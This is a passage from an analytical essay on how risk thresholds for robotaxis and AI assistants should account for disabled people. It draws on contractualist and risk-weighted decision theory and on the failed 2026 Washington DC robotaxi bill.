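The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about robotaxis. Suppose a service adds 1 in a million to each pedestrian's yearly risk of death, an expected loss of 1 unit. The blind rider from the worked example gains 5 units per trip after allowing for her own risk, or 1,000 units over 200 trips a year. Before anyone is harmed, her complaint against a ban is far larger than any pedestrian's complaint against the service. But in a city of several million people, the service will probably kill someone each year, and that person will have lost much more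 than the rider gains from a year of trips.

Endörfer defends a version of the ex post view in which the number of people affected can break a tie between equally serious complaints. Ambulances may speed, for example, if speeding would kill one person but driving slower would let two patients die. The same reasoning would permit robotaxis that prevent more deaths than they cause, but not a service that is certain to kill someone and saves nobody, even if it changed the lives of thousands of blind people. It would also forbid a great deal of ordinary driving, so I think most regulators would find it too demanding. Endörfer accepts that it is demanding, but considers this better than letting people cause foreseeable deaths for comparatively minor benefits.

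Others want to adjust the theory. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that some people are more cautious than others and could reasonably reject a threshold that others accept. She proposes adjusting for people's risk preferences. If a regulator adjusted for the average preference of the whole population, small groups would again have almost no influence.

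### Pedestrians whom the software may miss

Average crash rates can hide a danger similar to Vaccine 3. A self-driving car's software learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, which may include few people who sit low in a wheelchair, sweep a cane in front of them or walk with an unusual gait. The software might fail to detect such a person or wrongly predict where she will go next. A fleet could then be much safer than human drivers for most pedestrians but more dangerous for her.

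Imagine a city of a million pedestrians, 10,000 of whom use wheelchairs. The figures are invented.

| | With human drivers | With robotaxis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly risk of death, wheelchair users | 20 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Yearly risk of death, other pedestrians | 20 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Expected pedestrian deaths per year | 20 | 4.6 |

Deaths fall by 77%, so the robotaxis would pass an analysis that adds everything up. But the risk to wheelchair users triples, and few of them can ride in the cars. It is hard to see how this added risk could be part of an equitable system that works to their advantage.

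The evidence that real cars have this problem is mainly expert concern. The American Foundation for the Blind consulted 32 experts on AI and disability for a 2025 study, and Heydarian and colleagues report that the panel worried about how safely self-driving cars interact with disabled pedestrians. They recommend that developers test pedestrian detection with people who have a wide range of disabilities and ways of moving, and tell the public and regulators how they did it. These concerns are plausible, but they don't give a regulator a failure rate for wheelchair users or people with canes.

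Waymo's overall record doesn't show how often its cars injure wheelchair users, because it combines all pedestrians. Even a separate count might be too small to be useful for years. If wheelchair users are 1% of pedestrians and a fleet has injured 50 pedestrians, we would expect 0.5 injured wheelchair users at equal risk and about 1.5 at triple the risk. A count of one would fit either. Hansson describes the same difficulty with chemicals. If a substance raises the lung cancer rate among 1,000 people from 10.0% to 10.5%, the five extra cases can't be distinguished from chance. A regulator therefore needs controlled tests, such as driving the cars towards realistic dummies in wheelchairs on a closed track.

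Without such tests, Frick's view can permit a risk just because nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger imagines a vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 children because of their genes, and doctors who have lost the record of which children they are. Every child now seems to have a 99.9% chance that the vaccine will work, so Frick's view permits it, although it will still fail the same 1,000 children. In the same way, a company that never checked whom its software misses could tell a wheelchair user that, as far as anyone knew, her risk was average.

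Frick has a partial answer. According to Rüger, Frick allows people to act in ignorance only when the burden of finding out justifies it. Track tests would cost very little compared with building a robotaxi fleet, so their cost would hardly excuse a company for skipping them. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes judging a person's complaint by their objective risk instead of the risk given what others know. On that view, a wheelchair user in greater danger has a stronger complaint even if nobody has measured the danger.

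Her complaint need not lead to a ban. In the invented city, each wheelchair user loses an expected 40 units a year from the robotaxis, while a blind passenger would lose 1,000 from a ban. If those were the only options, the passenger would have the stronger complaint on the ex ante view. But the company could improve its software. Endörfer cites the principle that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk, which would allow wheelchair users to insist on better detection first.

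Paying people after they are injured would not be enough. Endörfer points out that some conduct, including discrimination, is wrong whatever compensation follows. If a company knew its cars often failed to detect wheelchair users and only set money aside for their injuries, its conduct would probably be wrong in this way.

### The harm of refusing

Regulators also cause harm when they refuse to allow robotaxis. A blind person may miss medical appointments or turn down a job because she can't get there, and pedestrians still face human drivers, who may be more dangerous. If the people who bear the consequences should have a say, that includes those left without transport.

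A defender of the bystander can reply that running over a pedestrian takes something from her, while declining to help the blind woman leaves her where she was. This distinction has some merit, and the law generally treats causing harm more severely than failing to help. But a ban stops a willing company from carrying a willing passenger, which is more than failing to help. The blind woman's starting point is not neutral either, because governments spent decades building cities around people who could drive.

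The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a fair system of risk-taking may have to remove, or compensate for, inequalities caused by disability. On that view, the city owes the blind passenger something, but not necessarily robotaxis. Reliable door-to-door transport with human drivers might meet that obligation with less danger to pedestrians, if the city would pay for it. A city would struggle to justify refusing both, especially if robotaxis would make its crossings safer for everyone.

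A regulator can set a separate limit for people whose crossings self-driving cars would make more dangerous. In the invented city, it could require the company to cut the risk to wheelchair users from 60 in a million to below 20 in a million before expanding the service. Wheelchair users would then be safer than they are with human drivers, and blind passengers would still get their rides, though some would have to wait.

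## The case for thresholds that vary with the user

An AI assistant that books trips or reads out letters can behave differently for each person who uses it. If each user's assistant takes the risks that user would take, nobody has to decide whether the default user is cautious or bold. On this view, we needed a single threshold only because every customer got the same product. The view doesn't extend to severe-risk thresholds, because a user's willingness to take risks in her own affairs gives an assistant no reason to help her endanger other people.

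### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, asks what attitude to risk an AI system should have when it acts for somebody. In its example, Nate and Kate both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, but only B takes reservations. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting into A. Nate tries A, while Kate books a table at B. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which of them wanted the booking.

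Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for such an assistant. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude, although users may be able to pick from a menu, as people do with conservative, moderate and aggressive retirement funds.

An assistant that shares its user's attitude to risk makes most sense when it acts in her name. If it sends her emails and arranges her meetings far more boldly than she would, it misrepresents her. She is also more likely to trust an assistant that acts as she would. And she may care about the risk itself as well as the result. Suppose her financial adviser secretly gambles her savings and wins. The bet was still bad for her if she hates having her savings at risk, though not if she cares only about the money.

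Off-the-shelf tools can serve people better than their own habits would. A saver who always picks the safest investment will probably retire with less than she could have had, even if a poor retirement is what she fears most. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's table of hypothetical returns from 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's worst loss along the way was 14%, and the aggressive one's was 44%. A developer can also test a few fixed tools and publish their records, such as how often users of each travel assistant miss their flights, which is much harder to do for a proxy that serves only one person.

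Some options fall between a single threshold for everyone and one fully matched to each user. A developer could copy users' attitudes to risk within limits, start everyone at a default and adjust it partway towards each user's attitudes, guess those attitudes from a user's demographic group, or set a different level of caution for each kind of task. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards offering users a choice of off-the-shelf tools, partly because a company shares responsibility when an AI acts recklessly on a user's behalf.

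They want the firmest limits where other people could get hurt. They imagine a passenger who dreads being late, and whose self-driving car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives him the best chance of arriving on time. That would endanger everyone else on the road, so the developer should rule it out whatever he wants.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also consider limits that protect users from themselves. For example, a developer might refuse to offer an investment assistant that would put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets. They admit that such limits are controversial. Disabled people have particular reason to be wary of them, because a setting that users can't change could repeat the overprotection that Perske saw in housing rules.

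### A formula for caution

An assistant that maximises expected value can't copy a cautious user, because it treats everyone as neutral about risk. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) uses risk-weighted expected utility, a formula that allows for caution.

Suppose a user can have something worth 4 to her for certain, or take an even chance of getting 10 or 0. The expected value of the gamble is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a neutral person gambles. Buchak's formula starts from the worst outcome, which the user is sure to get at least, and then adds the possible improvement:

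value = worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome).

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives to that probability. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². The gamble is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her, so she takes the sure 4.

| Attitude | Weight given to a 50% chance | Value of the gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold: r(p) is the square root of p | 0.71 | 7.1 | Gamble |
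| Neutral: r(p) is p | 0.5 | 5 | Gamble |
| Cautious: r(p) is p squared | 0.25 | 2.5 | Sure 4 |

All three people assign the same values to the outcomes and agree on the odds. They differ only in how much a merely possible improvement counts for them. Buchak thinks a wide range of these attitudes is reasonable, but not all of them. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case.

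For very small risks, squaring the probability of the better outcome has the same effect as setting b, the multiplier on perceived risk, to 2. A blind rider this cautious has a risk ceiling of about 5 in a million instead of 10.

### When the user's attitude is unknown

An AI assistant doesn't know how cautious a new user is. Buchak illustrates this problem with an acquaintance who has a painful shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. He could reasonably choose either for himself. Buchak thinks you should give him ice when choosing for him, because you don't know that he would risk the intense pain.

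Buchak's rule is that when you decide for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should apply heat. But if you knew that a sizeable minority of people would not take the risk, the fact that most people would is not enough reason to take it. Risk differs in this way from taste, since if you are buying the same man ice cream and most people prefer chocolate, you can sensibly buy chocolate. A developer who followed Buchak's rule would base the default setting on the most cautious reasonable users rather than the typical user.

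Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak doesn't justify this preference for caution, but she offers a justification in her 2017 article. Either treatment may leave your acquaintance worse off than the other would have, and you would then owe him an explanation. If you treated him for a pulled muscle and his spasm still hurts, it is a decent answer to say that it might have been a pulled muscle. The same kind of answer is a poor one if you treated him for a spasm and he is now in agony. Buchak concludes that worse outcomes need stronger justification.

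Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also harm people. A client whose financial planner was too cautious has missed a chance to make money, which would have been worth as much to her as the money she might have lost. Anyone who treats the loss as worse than the missed gain is already taking a cautious view, so the argument for caution assumes part of what it is meant to show. The objection is especially relevant to blind users. An assistant that refuses to read a blurred medicine label protects a blind woman from a wrong dose, but she may then have to wait hours for a neighbour to read it.

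A cautious default can even be one that nobody wants. In another of Buchak's examples, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, a driver may make her whole carpool late by stopping to fix the seatbelts, even if every passenger would have preferred to travel without them. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises the related objection that Buchak's wider theory of fair distribution can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences.

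But the rule covers only a user's unknown attitude to risk, so it still lets a developer allow more risk where the benefit is larger. An assistant may know how much a user would benefit even if it doesn't know how cautious she is, and even the cautious blind rider accepts more risk than a neutral sighted rider does. Of the four reasons why people disagree about a risk, benefit is the one with good evidence behind it in the surveys of blind and sighted people, and a setting based only on how bold users say they are would leave it out.

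### When the user's attitude is known

If you do know which risks your acquaintance is willing to take, Buchak advises you to choose as he would. She leaves open whether this holds when his attitude is unreasonable, and whether knowing his attitude is enough or he must also consent. An assistant may correctly infer from a woman's purchases that she is bold, but she hasn't agreed to let it take risks for her.

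Other philosophers doubt that we must defer even then. Luc Bovens, for example, thinks that someone who would feel responsible for a disaster may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. Johanna Thoma reviews the debate in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022).

Thoma gives the example of a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble has the smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient may prefer the certain loss. Suppose her doctor picks the gamble and she loses nothing. If her caution was only a strategy for living longer, she got everything she wanted, but if she also minded the danger for its own sake, she had reason to object to being exposed to it. Thoma finds the case for deference clear in the second situation and doubtful in the first, where the patient's caution might matter no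 more than a habit of picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces.

Respect for autonomy may be the deciding reason for deference in both situations. It is a strong reason in the case of disabled people, because others have so often made their decisions for them. But there is no agreement on what vulnerability implies when a person's attitude to risk is unknown. According to Thoma's review, Hecht would permit a bold choice that gives someone a chance of a minimally decent life, whereas Jonker sees vulnerability as a strong reason for caution.

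Companies may also be cautious for less admirable reasons. Marginal Revolution's blog post *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when losses were possible, by about a third of a standard deviation. There was no clear difference when only gains were at stake. Another meta-analysis, which Thoma cites, found no consistent shift towards caution. The researchers behind the first suggest that people want to avoid blame. A developer has the same incentive, because a user who acts on a label the assistant misread may sue, while a user it refused to help will probably just give up.

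### One user or a million

Even a developer who wants to defer to users has to decide whose point of view an artificial system should take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The system might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of such systems at once. These two points of view can lead to different decisions.

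In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, it will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and that seems neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such decisions in advance, the same caution looks unreasonable. Always choosing the first option saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

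Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger each time | 0.3% chance of killing one person | 0.1% chance of killing two people |
| Expected deaths over 100,000 such cases | 300 | 200 |

A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but a designer who programs that choice into every car should expect about 100 more deaths. Thoma points out that standard AI design, which maximises expected value, already reflects the designer's point of view, usually without anyone having argued for it.

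Thoma thinks both answers have drawbacks. If designers copy individual caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they don't, they impose one attitude to risk in matters where we used to let people differ, and users have to live with choices they would never have made. It also seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths when they were copying users, or to blame a user for a decision that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

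The designer's point of view is more convincing when the risk falls on third parties, as in both of Thoma's examples. It is hard to see why a driver's personal caution should decide how many of them die. But when an assistant handles a user's own money or medicine, adding up results across users is less persuasive, because a cautious user whose gamble fails gets nothing from other users' success.

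She may still want a bolder assistant for small decisions that she faces often. Suppose she chooses 100 times between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, with independent results. Always taking the sure option gives her 400. Always gambling gives her 500 on average, with only about a 2% chance of less than 400. By Buchak's formula, with the same squared weights that made her refuse a single gamble, the 100 gambles together are worth about 472, so she should accept them. A proxy that copied her choice about a single gamble each time would refuse them all, and so serve her badly, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

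These totals are reliable only if the results are independent. A million copies of one assistant may all misread the same new medicine label on the same day, and then the errors don't average out. A developer considering all its users together therefore has a reason to be cautious that no single user has.

The designer's point of view doesn't require the same threshold for everyone either. If an answer is worth five times more to blind users than to other users, a developer who wants the best total result should accept more risk of error for blind users. The moral proxy problem is a reason not to match thresholds to each user's boldness or caution, but a much weaker reason not to adjust them for what each user has to gain.

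### How settings go wrong

A personal setting helps only if it is accurate. Clatterbuck and colleagues review ways of measuring attitudes to risk and find that choices between imaginary lotteries measure these attitudes poorly. Different tests rank the same people in different orders of caution, and people become more cautious when real money is at stake. *Do unto others* (2026) also describes apparent instability in measured preferences and tests whether concern for other people's payoffs helps explain it. These findings should worry anyone who relies on choice experiments, though the FDA uses such experiments to learn about groups of patients, where random individual errors partly cancel out.

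A survey asked about 22,000 Germans directly how willing they were to take risks in general, and their answers were a fairly reliable guide to their overall attitude. But people's attitudes to risk also vary from one part of life to another. In the same data, a single underlying trait accounted for only about 60% of the variation in individual attitudes.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking each user to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting users into five groups. A travel assistant might get the most cautious group to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest group one hour before. It could then learn from a user's feedback about flights without applying those lessons to decisions about their health or savings.

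Assistants that learn from behaviour can wrongly infer that a user likes risk when he is acting out of need. A blind man may keep acting on uncertain descriptions of food labels because nobody is there to read the labels to him. If his assistant infers that he likes risk and starts to choose riskier investments for him, it has made the same mistake as someone who thinks blind people are enthusiastic about robotaxis because they like danger.

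Many users will never change the setting. If only 1 in 20 does, the default is the threshold for the other 95%, so the developer still has to decide which kind of user to set it for. People who need more help and don't know they can ask for it lose the most from a cautious default. A developer could avoid some of this by asking every user to choose a setting at the start, with examples of what each choice would change and how often the assistant would be wrong.

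A developer could let anyone choose an option such as "read unclear labels, and tell me how sure you are". A sighted person who has lost his glasses might want it too. Adjusting the setting automatically for users who say they are disabled would be worse. People shouldn't have to reveal a disability to get a useful product, and such a rule would reward people who falsely claim one to get help that the assistant refuses to others. Disability is also a poor guide to what someone wants. Blind people and wheelchair users, for example, differ over self-driving vehicles. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly worry that settings based on demographic averages treat people as stereotypes.

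A setting can also help a company shift blame onto its users. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. She says she believed an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it, and the car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a person's approval counts only if she has enough information and enough time to use it. By that standard, someone who once moved a slider to "bold" hasn't accepted every mistake her assistant later makes.

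Personal settings are least suitable for machines that share a space with other people. If each passenger could choose how boldly a robotaxi drives, a pedestrian's safety would depend on who was inside it. Passengers could suffer too. Thoma cites an argument by Gogoll and Müller that each passenger might pick a selfish setting even though all would prefer everyone to pick a considerate one. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) explains that a single user takes the behaviour of all other cars as given, while a regulator can ask which driving styles would be safest for everybody together. A robotaxi passenger can reasonably choose where the car picks her up, or whether to spend ten more minutes on board to be dropped at the right door, but she should not decide how close the car passes to a man with a cane.

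## Disputes over robotaxis and what divides the four views

A passenger can choose where a robotaxi drops her off, but somebody has to decide for the whole city whether robotaxis may operate. Washington DC's council tried to make that decision in 2026. Blind people and wheelchair users both wanted better transport but disagreed about whether robotaxis should start service before wheelchair users could ride in them.

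### The Washington bill

Companies may test self-driving cars in Washington, D.C., only with a human operator inside. In the spring of 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, proposed allowing driverless tests, followed by paid rides from January 2028. Waymo had stepped up its lobbying of the city that year, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026).

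Allen's bill, the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), sets a fixed benchmark. It would let the transport department refuse a permit to a company whose cars put "any roadway user" at greater risk of injury or death than a human driver of average competence would. This benchmark is more lenient than the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

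A company would first have to test its cars in the city for at least 180 days and 250,000 miles, which is too little driving to show whether they meet the benchmark. At the rates Waymo estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco, human drivers would have only 0.5 to 1.7 injury crashes over that distance, so a company could easily have none by luck. The department could also consider driving in other cities, where Waymo has a long record but a newcomer may have none.

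The committee's hearing on 13 July lasted ten hours and drew testimony from more than 80 people and organisations (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that support came mainly from industry, business and community groups. Unions, ride-hail drivers and some advocacy organisations opposed the bill, citing safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers.

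Several blind witnesses wanted robotaxis soon. Kagan-Kans reports that Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind said she "experienced freedom" on her first driverless ride, in Phoenix. In the council's *AVs in DC?* (2026), her colleague Scott Thornhill called self-driving cars a "game changer", as ride-hailing had been.

Some wheelchair users drew a different lesson from ride-hailing. Washington let Uber and Lyft in more than a decade ago without requiring accessible vehicles, although taxi companies must make 20% of their fleets accessible. Kagan-Kans reports that wheelchair-accessible taxi service has since got worse. Allen's bill required only an app that disabled people could use to request and receive rides. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user, told the hearing this was "déjà vu all over again". Some wheelchair users wanted the city to keep robotaxis out until companies had vehicles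 they could board.

Waymo replied that it doesn't build cars and had found no electric model both fully wheelchair-accessible and suitable for its equipment. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* quotes the head of the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, who found this reply "a little ironic". Taxi companies don't own most of their vehicles either, and the city still applies the 20% rule to them.

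Allen published a revised bill in November that went some way towards meeting these objections.

| | May bill | November bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet limit | 200 cars per company, which the transport department could raise | 200 per company and 800 in the city, which only a new law could raise |
| Wheelchair-accessible robotaxis | No requirement | From January 2032, or 18 months after one enters service elsewhere in the US if that is sooner; 20% of fleets by 2034 |
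| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Money left after running costs | Half to public transport, half to retraining drivers | Half to public transport; the rest shared between retraining and disabled people's transport for three years, then all to accessibility |
| Drivers' right to organise | None | Yes |

Two days later the committee voted the bill down, Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, describes a debate about lost jobs and public safety. The vote put the question off until at least 2027.

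### London and Las Vegas

Uber began offering rides in 15 self-driving cars in London in September 2026, with a safety driver in each. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, Giles (2026) interviewed disabled campaigners and researchers who had doubts. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer, said that the software often mistakes wheelchairs for bikes. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, pointed out that many passengers need a driver to help them find the taxi or use a ramp. But she also called an end to drivers refusing guide dogs "an exciting prospect".

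Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, complained of a "disability diversion", in which companies answer any criticism of self-driving cars by saying the cars will save disabled people. Williams thinks the real problem is inaccessible public transport. RNIB, a charity for blind people, was more hopeful but wanted companies to consider accessibility from the start.

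The Nevada dispute concerns an existing state law that requires driverless car companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request. Most do so by paying another company to send one with a human driver. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, reports that in August the state allowed Waymo to run 1,000 cars around Las Vegas before it had such a contract. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state to halt the service. Waymo said it would comply with the law, while the regulator said it did not have to respond to petitions once it had made a decision.

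### What each view would recommend

Someone who wants one fixed benchmark for everyone would have supported the threshold in Allen's bill. Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they are easily safer than a driver of average competence. Making Waymo wait until 2028 or limiting it to 200 cars is hard to justify on crash risk alone, though a limit makes sense for a company without an established record. Someone who prefers to follow the public's judgement has less evidence to use, because no survey described here asked Washington's residents how much risk they would accept. The committee's vote is a poor substitute, since its members were also weighing jobs.

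Those who give more weight to the people with the most to gain would probably want robotaxis sooner, and would care who got the rides. Rogers estimates that a third or more of a company's cars would be out of service at any time, so a limit of 800 would leave about 530 on the road. If each car gave 20 rides a day (an invented figure) and the rides were shared evenly among the city's roughly 700,000 residents, each person would get about one ride every two months, which would do little for a blind person's independence. About 17,000 residents have a vision disability, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026). Reserving a quarter of the rides for them would give each about one a week.

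This view doesn't automatically favour blind people over wheelchair users. A wheelchair user might gain as much as a blind person, but only from a car she can board. A supporter would therefore want a deadline for accessible vehicles, and might delay the service if that would make companies build them faster. I doubt it would, because Waymo already operates in many other cities, and a refusal from one more gives it little reason to redesign its cars. The deadline in the November bill is also weak before 2032, because it takes effect early only if somebody puts an accessible robotaxi into service elsewhere.

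People who start from those exposed to the risk would let the cars run if they made the streets safer for pedestrians and cyclists, which Waymo's overall record suggests they would. They could also cite the bill's phrase "any roadway user", which, read literally, would bar a fleet that was safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous for wheelchair users. But the bill would require companies to report only the number of crashes and the severity of injuries, so the city could not tell whether wheelchair users were at greater risk. People who hold this view would add that information to the reports. The cyclists' association WABA (2026), whose members would share the road with robotaxis whether or not they ever hired one, praised the bill's "careful, cautious approach".

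Letting the threshold vary with the user does little to help the council decide whether to issue permits, since a passenger can't choose how much danger her car poses to other people. It is more useful for deciding how the service should work. One passenger may want a sound that guides her to the car, and another may want a human driver who will carry her bags. The council could require companies to provide the sound and to keep human drivers available through a partner, so that passengers who need help don't lose it.

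### Who gains and who is in danger

People who hold the four views would agree about a car that made everyone safer and that everyone could use. They disagree when one person's ride puts someone else in danger. Judging by Waymo's crash rates, passengers and pedestrians both benefit on average, so the conflict between them looks smaller than the philosophical arguments suggest. The conflict could still be serious for disabled pedestrians if the software is worse at detecting them, which track tests would probably show sooner than crash reports.

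Robotaxis could also harm wheelchair users in a way that crash reports would not record. Taxis provide about 96% of Washington's wheelchair-accessible rides, more than 166,000 in 2025, according to NOTUS. If robotaxis took enough of the taxis' other passengers, some taxi companies might close, leaving wheelchair users worse off than they are today. Under the simple rule, their benefit from robotaxis would then be negative, even if the cars never hit anyone.

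This fear is based mostly on what happened after Uber and Lyft arrived, but other things may have hurt the taxis in those years. Researchers could compare waiting times for accessible taxis before and after Waymo's launch in other cities. If waits increased more there than in similar cities without robotaxis, Washington would have good reason to pay for accessible taxis from the first day of robotaxi service.

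### One group or several

Disabled people in Washington disagreed more about what should happen first than about the aim. The American Foundation for the Blind asked the council to encourage robotaxis and also to require a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Case told NOTUS that she supported "the wider disability community getting their needs met". National organisations of blind people and of wheelchair users also lobby together through the CCD Transportation Task Force. DREDF, a disability rights organisation, reports a proposal to give companies exemptions from federal vehicle rules only if their fleets include wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

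People who agree on the aim can still disagree about what a council should do in the meantime. Suppose that, without a ban, inaccessible robotaxis would start in 2028 and accessible ones in 2032. If a ban on inaccessible robotaxis brought the accessible ones forward to 2031, blind residents would lose three years of rides so that wheelchair users could gain one. If the ban had no effect on the date, blind residents would lose four years of rides and wheelchair users would gain nothing. Wheelchair users could reply that companies will always promise accessible vehicles in a few years, and that a city has the most power over a company before it lets the company in.

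Waymo works with local organisations in some cities to provide accessible vehicles with human drivers, and it told NOTUS that it was considering a similar service for Washington. Brickl objects that such rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. If the law required the same price and waiting time, wheelchair users would have much less to lose from an early launch.

A survey could ask blind people and wheelchair users to choose between launching robotaxis now, launching them now alongside human-driven accessible vans, and launching later with accessible robotaxis. It could vary the length of the delay to find out how long blind people would wait for wheelchair users to be included, and what wheelchair users would accept in return for letting the service start. A regulator who cites "disabled people's judgement" without such evidence is choosing between the two groups without admitting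 it.

### Compared with what?

Robotaxis compare very well with the transport many disabled Washingtonians have now. In a survey, Brady and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of ride-hail users with guide dogs had had trips dropped. Kagan-Kans notes that nearly half of users with canes or sighted guides had too. Dogs are therefore only part of the problem. These figures count people rather than trips, so they don't show how often drivers refuse. The refusals do seem to affect major decisions, since the American Foundation for the Blind says some guide-dog users don't expect to replace their dog when it retires.

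The city's paratransit, a door-to-door service for disabled people, is a poor alternative. Passengers have to book at least a day ahead, and Stanley told NOTUS that a 20-minute trip can take an hour because of other stops. Kelly Mack, a wheelchair user, and her husband once went to the airport a day before an early flight because the service couldn't guarantee them an accessible vehicle in time.

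Critics such as Williams compare robotaxis with what a city could provide instead. The American Foundation for the Blind's national survey gives them some support. Heydarian and colleagues found that 98% of respondents thought it at least somewhat important for cities to have good public transport, while 47% said the same about companies developing self-driving cars. Among people who didn't drive, 96% called good public transport extremely important.

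But respondents rated the two separately and didn't have to choose between them. Someone who wants good buses may also want a robotaxi for the last half-mile, as Williams acknowledges. Researchers could learn which option people would choose by asking them to divide a fixed budget among more frequent buses, better paratransit and subsidised robotaxi rides.

Washington may soon provide a test. Its council has approved a separate bill on taxis and ride-hailing in a first vote, and the final vote is expected on 15 December 2026. Davidson (2026) reports in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility* that the bill would fine companies for long delays to wheelchair-accessible rides and for failing to complete them. A 25-cent charge on other trips would help pay for accessible vehicles. The bill would also forbid drivers to refuse passengers with service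 animals, but drivers already ignore the law on guide dogs, so another ban may change little unless the city enforces it.

The city could send blind testers, some with guide dogs and some without, to book rides before and after the law takes effect. If refusals fell sharply, blind passengers would have less reason to accept a robotaxi's risk. Until then, I think it is fairer to compare robotaxis with the service people have now, plus any improvement that has a budget and a date, because people can't travel on services that the city only ought to provide.

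### If the cars never crashed

Even if a company could prove that its robotaxis would never hurt anyone, and so met every threshold discussed so far, much of the opposition in Washington would remain. In a statement reproduced on a local blog (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*), Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the city's presumptive next mayor, called rushing to legalise the cars "irresponsible" because of the jobs that AI may displace. Wheelchair users would still be unable to board, and Brickl's complaint in Nevada would be just as strong.

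Some opponents do care about safety, and crash rates don't measure all of it. In the letter introducing the bill, Allen mentions robotaxis that stopped working after a power cut and others that illegally passed a stopped school bus. Such failures may be good evidence that a car isn't ready, even if they injure nobody. The city could set separate limits for them, such as how long a stalled car may block a road.

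There is less evidence on jobs. The May bill required the city to study the effect on drivers within 180 days of becoming law, so the report could have come out before the first paid ride. By a rough estimate, the November bill would have had a limited effect at first. If each of the 530 cars on the road did the work of three drivers, about 1,600 of the city's 35,000 gig workers would lose their jobs. Drivers might reasonably fear that the council would later raise the limit.

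A company can repay lost wages, unlike lost lives, but drivers would have received so little under the bill that they had good reason to oppose even a perfectly safe car. If each car drove 150 miles a day, the charge of 7.5 cents a mile would raise about $2.2 million a year. A quarter of that would go to retraining in the first three years, which is about $340 a year for each displaced driver before the city deducted its running costs.

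Cost also limits what disabled passengers gain. In the national survey, 22% of disabled people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they couldn't afford another ride, compared with 14% of non-disabled riders. The sample was unusually well educated, so the problem is probably worse among disabled people in general. A trial that gave some blind residents cheap robotaxi rides, and others the same amount of money to spend on any transport, would show how much they value the robotaxi itself.

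## What disabled people report about AI assistants

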